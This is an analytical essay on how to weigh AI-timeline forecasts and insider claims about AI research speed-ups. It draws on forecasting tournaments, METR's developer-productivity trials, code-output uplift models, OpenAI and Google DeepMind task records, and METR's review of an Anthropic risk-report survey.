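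A closer test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast 172 quantities and events, from AI test scores to nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of them concerned AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

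| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

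The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though even the experts thought each one less likely than not. The outcomes are far from independent, because the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models was behind all four. It is therefore fairer to treat them as little more than one question, which favours the experts' numbers by perhaps 3 to 1. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

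The experts' lead on AI in the same tournament may reflect knowledge of AI, or just a tendency to expect a lot from their own fields. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

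Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts scored almost equally. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Choosing the right kind of person helped much less, since the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a modeller cannot use it to decide whose date for advanced AI to adopt.

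### Why AI experts are not frontier staff

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month or so. An early round, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 participants: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Only about a fifth came from industry, and that group was not limited to frontier developers. The institute found that leaders of AI companies expected far faster progress than the panel did, but that the different kinds of expert on the panel differed little in their forecasts. If working in industry gave people much better information, one would expect the industry members' forecasts to differ more from the others'.

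The newest results on dates come from the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition required an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

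The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which is easier to check. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. METR's November update suggests that AI has already reached about eight hours, years before either group expected.

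In this case superforecasters came closer than experts, the reverse of the 2022 result. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the panel included too few staff from frontier AI companies to show whether they would have done better.

Outsiders caught an error in one of the panel's earlier results. The institute had asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but it reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain of rapid progress who expected only 23% of fellow panellists to recognise it would have answered 23%. titotal, who had reviewed the AI 2027 model, published an explanation of the mistake, and the institute revised its report, as a reader notes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

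Surveys of AI researchers have a similar gap in coverage. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that almost 20,000 invitations produced 1,580 usable replies. The survey team believes that frontier developers' staff are under-represented because their companies now publish less at those venues. An academic who works on one type of algorithm may never have trained a large model, and has no more access to unreleased models than any other outsider.

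These researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. In the 2016 survey, the median date for tasks was 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether such shifts reflect evidence or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2042 date fits that habit because it is 18 years after the survey, but the 2061 date was 45 years away and did not fit.

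There is some evidence that knowledge of AI helps forecasters, but very little direct evidence about insiders. People without inside access have sometimes done well. In 2025, the combined forecast in a public survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Selection, money and shared culture

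People who already expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI research. This would make the field's average forecast too early even if working in AI taught nobody anything about dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. It treats this gap as a likely upper limit on the bias, because greater expertise could also explain the gap.

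Anthropic expects very powerful AI by early 2027, while the expert panel's date is 2050. This gap is similar in size, although the definitions differ. The same two explanations could explain it, and the gap alone is not enough to decide between them.

Years ago, AI Impacts concluded that AI researchers in general expected human-level AI too soon, but later events have cast doubt on part of its analysis. The researchers' median date has since moved much earlier, and they have been too cautious about particular tasks. In 2022 they expected AI to need until about 2027 to write simple Python code, but by 80,000 Hours' account it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Self-selection can bias a forecast even if other errors are larger.

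Insiders have a financial reason to talk up progress. A company that needs investors benefits when they believe its product will soon do most office work, and employees who own shares benefit too. Publicly traded companies have a similar reason to encourage high expectations, though securities law punishes some false claims. These motives explain what executives say in public better than they explain what an engineer would say in an anonymous survey.

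Shared culture also weakens the evidence, because colleagues see the same demonstrations, hear the same arguments and so tend to make similar mistakes. If ten forecasters' errors are independent, averaging their estimates cuts the variance to 10% of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%. A modeller should therefore give much less weight to agreement among ten colleagues than to agreement among ten strangers.

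Insiders also have reasons to understate progress. Researchers who remember earlier collapses in AI funding may avoid predicting early dates to protect the field's credibility. Companies do not want to tell competitors which methods work. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress, which gives the company a reason to prefer estimates below that level.

Employment can also keep a good forecaster quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before he worked at a frontier developer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as remarkably accurate up to early 2025, despite errors such as placing American chip export controls two years late. Its author, Scott Alexander, was by then working with Kokotajlo, so his assessment is not independent. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post and limited what he could say publicly about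 the future, and the promised sequel appeared only after he had left.

Whether insiders' extra knowledge outweighs all this depends on two quantities:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an outsider's forecast of the date of some milestone has no bias but a standard deviation of four years, which gives a mean squared error of 4² = 16. An insider's private information reduces the standard deviation to two years, but optimism makes the forecast three years too early on average. The insider's mean squared error is 3² + 2² = 13, slightly better than the outsider's. If the bias were four years, it would be 20, which is worse than the outsider's.

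With the first set of figures, averaging the two estimates gives a smaller error than using either alone. The bias halves to 1.5 years and, if the errors are independent, the variance falls to 5, for a total error of about 7. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates a weakness in the argument's last step. Even if insiders are more accurate than anyone else, a modeller may do better by combining their estimates with other people's than by letting insiders alone set the values.

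### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the White House's science office, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Dario Amodei had earlier described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view.

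Greenblatt examined the forecast that autumn for Redwood Research and found it hard to tell how confident Anthropic was. In its formal submission to the science office, Anthropic said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei acknowledged in his original essay that it might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

On his reading, powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with most scientific work and remote office jobs. He said the forecast would be wrong if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

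Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt built some by compressing the timeline of the AI 2027 story to 60% of its length. The table compares these predictions with his own forecast.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, path to powerful AI | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026, path to powerful AI | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
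| September 2026, path to powerful AI | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026, path to powerful AI | AI does nearly all the engineering | Nearly all |
| December 2026, Greenblatt's own forecast | 1.75 times | Nearly one day |

He mainly argued that this path ran far ahead of every trend he could find. Extending METR's time horizon trend gave a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026, and he guessed that horizons on a company's own tasks were half as long. He also expected the last stretch to be slow, because AI usually takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones, and because even engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%.

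Greenblatt took one counterargument more seriously than the rest. In eighteen months, AI had gone from hardly being able to do software work on its own to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough for AI to do all of it. This made him less sure of the time-horizon trend, but he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI automated all engineering by the end of 2026.

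A year later, his numbers look too low, but better than the path he built for Anthropic. METR's November figure was about a working week, or 40 hours, which by his conversion is 20 hours on company tasks. That is roughly two and a half times the working day he forecast, but far short of the many months that the path to powerful AI required by September.

His forecasts were less accurate for large software projects whose results AI can easily check for itself. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times METR's and came to believe they were about 20 times as long. In April 2026 he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He had moved in the opposite direction after GPT-5 appeared in 2025, roughly halving his odds of full automation within three years, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline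 updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. thezvi reports that he expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, the year METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled.

Anthropic's forecast has not yet failed Greenblatt's test, which runs until July 2027. But by May 2026 Clark's own odds were lower than the forecast implied. He gave a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Powerful AI as Anthropic describes it could presumably do that, so these odds put the chance of it arriving by early 2027 well below 50%. In October Clark decided that 2027 was the more likely year after all, but he did not specify early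 2027.

Other insiders gave different dates, so a modeller who asked insiders for a parameter in 2025 would have got an answer that depended on who replied. Jared Kaplan told the Guardian that AI might begin to improve itself between 2027 and 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named March 2028 as a goal for automated AI research and warned that the date could be quite wrong. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark with timelines as short as the official one, though he thought many others there had timelines only somewhat longer.

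### Whether outsiders ignored the warnings

Forecasters outside the companies sharply revised their forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Their largest single reason for the change was METR's report from inside Anthropic.

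Zvi Mowshowitz thought this reaction came much too late. He wrote that people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information pointed to short timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he told people "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago" and asked whether they had really needed three METR staff before they could believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying.

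The strength of this charge depends on how often the companies would have made the same statements if they had been false. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI has greatly sped up a company's research. If the company would announce this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the announcement raises the probability only to 27%. Suppose also that METR would report a speed-up 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A METR report of a speed-up then raises the probability from 27% to 75%, so a forecaster with these beliefs was right to wait for METR.

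If the company would make a false announcement only 20% of the time, its announcement alone should have raised the probability to 53%. Mowshowitz's position amounts to assuming a low rate of false announcements. The early-2027 forecast is evidence for a higher rate, because Anthropic's public dates were earlier than one of its founders was prepared to bet on a year later. Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Greenblatt's understanding was that this had not happened in time, though he called the situation complicated.

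Mowshowitz has a better argument against anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' account. He asked what people had thought a METR report from inside Anthropic would find, since a forecaster who is confident about a report's findings should change the forecast before reading it. But he also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to progress as fast as the recent figures showed. They may have been wrong to doubt the insiders, but their surprise was consistent with their earlier beliefs.

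Mowshowitz also did not want forecasters to simply adopt the insiders' dates. He put the chance of AI replacing the best human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's new forecast, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

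## How accurate insiders are about their own speed-up

The AI Futures Project now bases its forecasts on coding uplift at frontier developers, and much of the public evidence about that uplift comes from asking the staff. Researchers can check workers' accounts of their current speed by timing the work, though nobody can yet check a forecast for 2027.

### METR's trial of 2025

METR made that comparison in early 2025, with AI tools that are now more than a year and a half old. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

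The programmers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. They earned $150 an hour and completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per job |
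|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is far from the 20% time saving the programmers thought they had made. In terms of speed, they believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier developers, were further off than the programmers.

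Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

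Several of these reasons for the slowdown would matter less in other jobs. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier randomised trial of 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster on one complex task, with a large margin of error. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects other programmers, and a worse guide to the effects of 2026 AI. The more lasting result of the trial that found the slowdown is that skilled people could use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saved them time.

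### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

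METR nevertheless thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up by then, perhaps by a lot, because the experiment had lost the people and tasks that AI could speed up most. More programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

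Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Using AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the programmer keeps the two jobs where AI saves the most time out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

Time records had also become unreliable, because people who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, assigned tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for every task or for none. These all-or-none trials would stop people from holding back tasks, but would drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

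Surveys are cheaper and have no such dropouts, but they rely on people's estimates of their own speed-up, which the first trial showed can be wrong. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

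### What "four times as productive" would mean

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an internal survey in which staff estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic called the result "consistent with our own internal experience", but outsiders could not tell what Anthropic meant by productivity.

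Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, proposed a hypothetical trade to test whether AI quadruples productivity at Anthropic. The company would give up its AI, and in exchange every technical employee would do four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. If AI does quadruple productivity, Anthropic should value the two options equally.

Several weaker claims sound similar. AI might be as useful as having four times as many employees, which is a smaller benefit because many people are less useful than a few very fast ones. Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, though people would have skipped some of it. Or AI might do most of the work by some measure, such as lines of code. A company could fail Greenblatt's test even if all three claims were true.

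Greenblatt estimated the uplift at about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering, both with low confidence. He thought well-informed people at Anthropic would also put it nearer 1.5 than 4. Under his formula, an uplift of 4 would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, while 1.55 would make it about 1.2 times as fast. That 1.2 times figure is close to Dario Amodei's guess, in a podcast interview that February, that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15% to 20%. But Amodei spoke before the release of Mythos Preview, and "total" could mean several things.

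Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe the uplift was truly fourfold, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought.

Some readers of the post suggested how staff could sincerely overestimate the company's overall speed-up. If AI speeds up only the slowest step of a project fourfold, the next slowest step soon limits the whole project. Staff who have just received a new model may also think of the tasks it has transformed and overlook the ones that now delay them. Other readers doubted that bottlenecks explained much of the gap, or pointed out that a company can move people to the new bottleneck.

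One reader asked what evidence Greenblatt would ever accept if he dismissed a survey. He replied that he also talked to Anthropic employees and used the model himself. He proposed a better survey, preferably run by an outside group, of people who understood the definitions and had thought about them. Zvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic later published more about the Mythos survey in another model's system card. Greenblatt welcomed the extra detail.

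### From eight times the code to twice the output

The amount of code people write is easier to measure than their productivity. In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research each person at Anthropic was getting done from the eightfold rise in the code that its contributors merged each day.

Kwa first assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and that researchers used to spend half their time coding. A standard economic formula (the Cobb-Douglas function) then gives

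uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The share of one half is roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked. The uplift depends heavily on this share, and would be exactly 2 if the share were one third and 1.7 if it were a quarter. Kwa admits substantial uncertainty about the share but keeps it fixed throughout.

Another assumption is how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two things are useful only together. Kwa tried a range of values for it.

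| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If extra code is of little use alone, researchers will have moved their time to other work, so only an enormous speed-up per hour could have produced eight times the code. A modest speed-up is enough if code can replace other work, because researchers will then have spent more time coding. The rows agree this closely partly by luck, since agreement is best when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. Anthropic could measure how its researchers now spend their time to find out which row is most accurate.

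Kwa also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, which makes the estimate conservative. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise to 3.2. But AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The first assumption is the weakest, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed change when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would cut Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that verbose code explains much more than that, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and the newer models did not seem much more verbose.

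The trial also gives a stronger reason not to measure productivity by counting code. On tasks of the same expected length, programmers wrote 47% more lines with AI but took 19% longer. A company that tracked only lines per hour would have seen a gain of about 24%, even though the tasks took longer to finish.

Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, including a chart of how every task in a project depends on the others. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

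Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, agreed that 2 was plausible but objected to relying so heavily on a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Rush also questioned whose code the average covers, since a few very heavy users can raise a mean.

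Kwa estimates that Anthropic's pace would double at an uplift of about 3.5, while Greenblatt's figure is 5.3. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent but leaves out the progress that comes from larger training runs. With that progress included, an uplift of 2.8 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and Rush's version makes it 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic could narrow that range by having experienced engineers judge a sample of its merged code.

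### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind recorded

In November 2026 OpenAI published something closer to a direct measurement, an estimate of how often its agents finished research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of task, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates in addition to OpenAI's own summary.

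| Research task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These figures are estimates too. For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge each session and left out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also warned that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

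In its September report, OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone were failing about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both statements can be true because the intern works under human direction, but a forecaster who read only the first would choose very different parameters from one who read only the second.

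OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much they would give up for three more months with the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, when asked separately, 30% of its computing power. Giving up 40% of headcount implies that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7 in staff numbers. The figure would be lower by Greenblatt's stricter test. The question was hypothetical, but it made people weigh agents against something they value, and the uplift implied by their answers was much lower than Anthropic's 4.

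OpenAI's researchers still gave people most of the credit for new ideas. According to Infobae, those who worked on post-training and safety monitoring attributed every core idea in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to humans. For the newer model, some pretraining researchers said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had supplied key insights. An outside test also showed that agents' judgement is still weak. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both results.

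This activity had a modest effect on OpenAI's overall rate of progress. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. That is 17% faster, although the two indices use different benchmarks.

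Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up of AI research from start to finish, based largely on a survey of 12 senior staff. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. The company's index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more investment and computing power.

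The same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to move towards recursive self-improvement. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* adds that he also credited self-improvement with faster model development.

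These statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can help with every new model without measurably changing the pace, and a real 30% speed-up could easily fail a test of statistical significance. Google had also released more models since October. But Google had different incentives on the two occasions. Finding no speed-up in a safety report supports a low risk rating, while a newspaper interview is a chance to tell investors that Google has caught up with its rivals. The October report is the better evidence because it came with figures that readers can examine, and those figures don't rule out a moderate speed-up.

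### Whether task records contradict the benchmarks

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these company records discredit forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and broken tools. Benchmark scores would imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam finds that this gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. He also calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

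Much of the gap in level arises because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR mostly timed people who were new to the code. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with and few penalties for a single mistake. METR's contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, that difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The benchmark is also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

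A constant gap would delay a forecast without overturning it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's recent pace. A widening gap would be more serious, because it would mean useful ability is growing more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

OpenAI's success rates for the two bands of task length allow a rough check. Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to these figures gives a horizon at 50% success of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but faster than its old trend of seven. At 80% success, the horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data, but the pattern fits Naam's finding that agents have become much better at long tasks while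 remaining unreliable at short ones.

The best answer to Naam is therefore that the widening gap depends on the success rate a forecaster needs. An AI that fails one in five 15-minute jobs cannot replace a programmer, so his figures are a good reason to expect an Automated Coder later than the benchmark trend implies. They are weaker evidence about uplift, because an agent that finishes half of its longer tasks can still save a lot of time if a person can easily spot the failures. Researchers may also be giving agents harder jobs as they improve, which would hold success rates down.

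Naam acknowledges that METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic despite such failures, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of that acceleration.

### Which statements deserve weight

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were good at predicting how long each job would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. They knew from years of experience which jobs were long and which were short. But they misjudged the effect of AI because they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

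Insiders therefore deserve most trust about things they have recorded or watched happen. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main technical help channels. Several teams have seen attendance fall at their help sessions, and one has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. These facts do not depend on anyone's sense of being faster, but inferring an uplift from them usually requires a contestable assumption, as when Kwa and Rush drew different conclusions from the same count of code.

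Estimates for specific tasks come next. They depend on who judges success and which jobs people delegate, but a reviewer with access can check a sample of them. They also show where agents fail, which a single speed-up multiplier does not.

Overall impressions are the weakest evidence, and a modeller should not enter one directly as a parameter. They may still help measure change. If the same people answer the same question every few months and always exaggerate by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the ratio between their answers. The rise in Anthropic's staff polls from about 4 to about 12 within a year may therefore be more informative than either number, if Anthropic asked the same group the same question.

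## Outside reviewers given inside access

Judging a staff survey requires seeing the questions and the individual replies, but companies seldom publish either. In 2026 Anthropic twice gave METR's staff internal material of this kind to assess as outsiders, first for a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and later for a much longer study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

### Sixteen replies about Claude Opus 4.6

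In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of AI autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

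Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a less reassuring answer, so Anthropic contacted them. It said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. But METR disclosed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing reply as a no.

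The count was clearly wrong. One person had not directly answered, and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR could find the mistake only because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up.

METR's other objections concerned the survey's design and what Anthropic inferred from it. METR could grade an objection as minor, significant or critical, and it graded none as critical.

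| Objection | METR's grade | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing reply as a no | Significant | Reading the replies |
| The lowest answer on offer was "below 50%" | Significant | Asking again with finer options |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Comparing their answers with measurements |
| Anthropic considered only the full automation of research | Significant | Evidence on how much partial automation speeds research up |
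| Anthropic did not argue why AI research would be the first dangerous field to go | Significant | Comparing AI's progress across fields |
| Only 16 people replied | Minor | Asking more people |
| The wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Asking with neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave high answers | Minor | Following up with everyone |

The most serious problem was the coarse answer scale. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 honest and identical replies could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding a "below 1%" option or letting people write any percentage.

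The effect of the survey's wording is harder to judge. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards low answers. METR had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard in the follow-up, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

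The dispute about the threat matters most for forecasting. Anthropic considered the risk low so long as AI could not do a researcher's whole job. METR replied that if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, it might speed up progress enormously even while people still chose the direction. By the autumn, Anthropic's researchers were telling METR that AI was accelerating their work mainly by assisting them, a possibility the February argument had left out.

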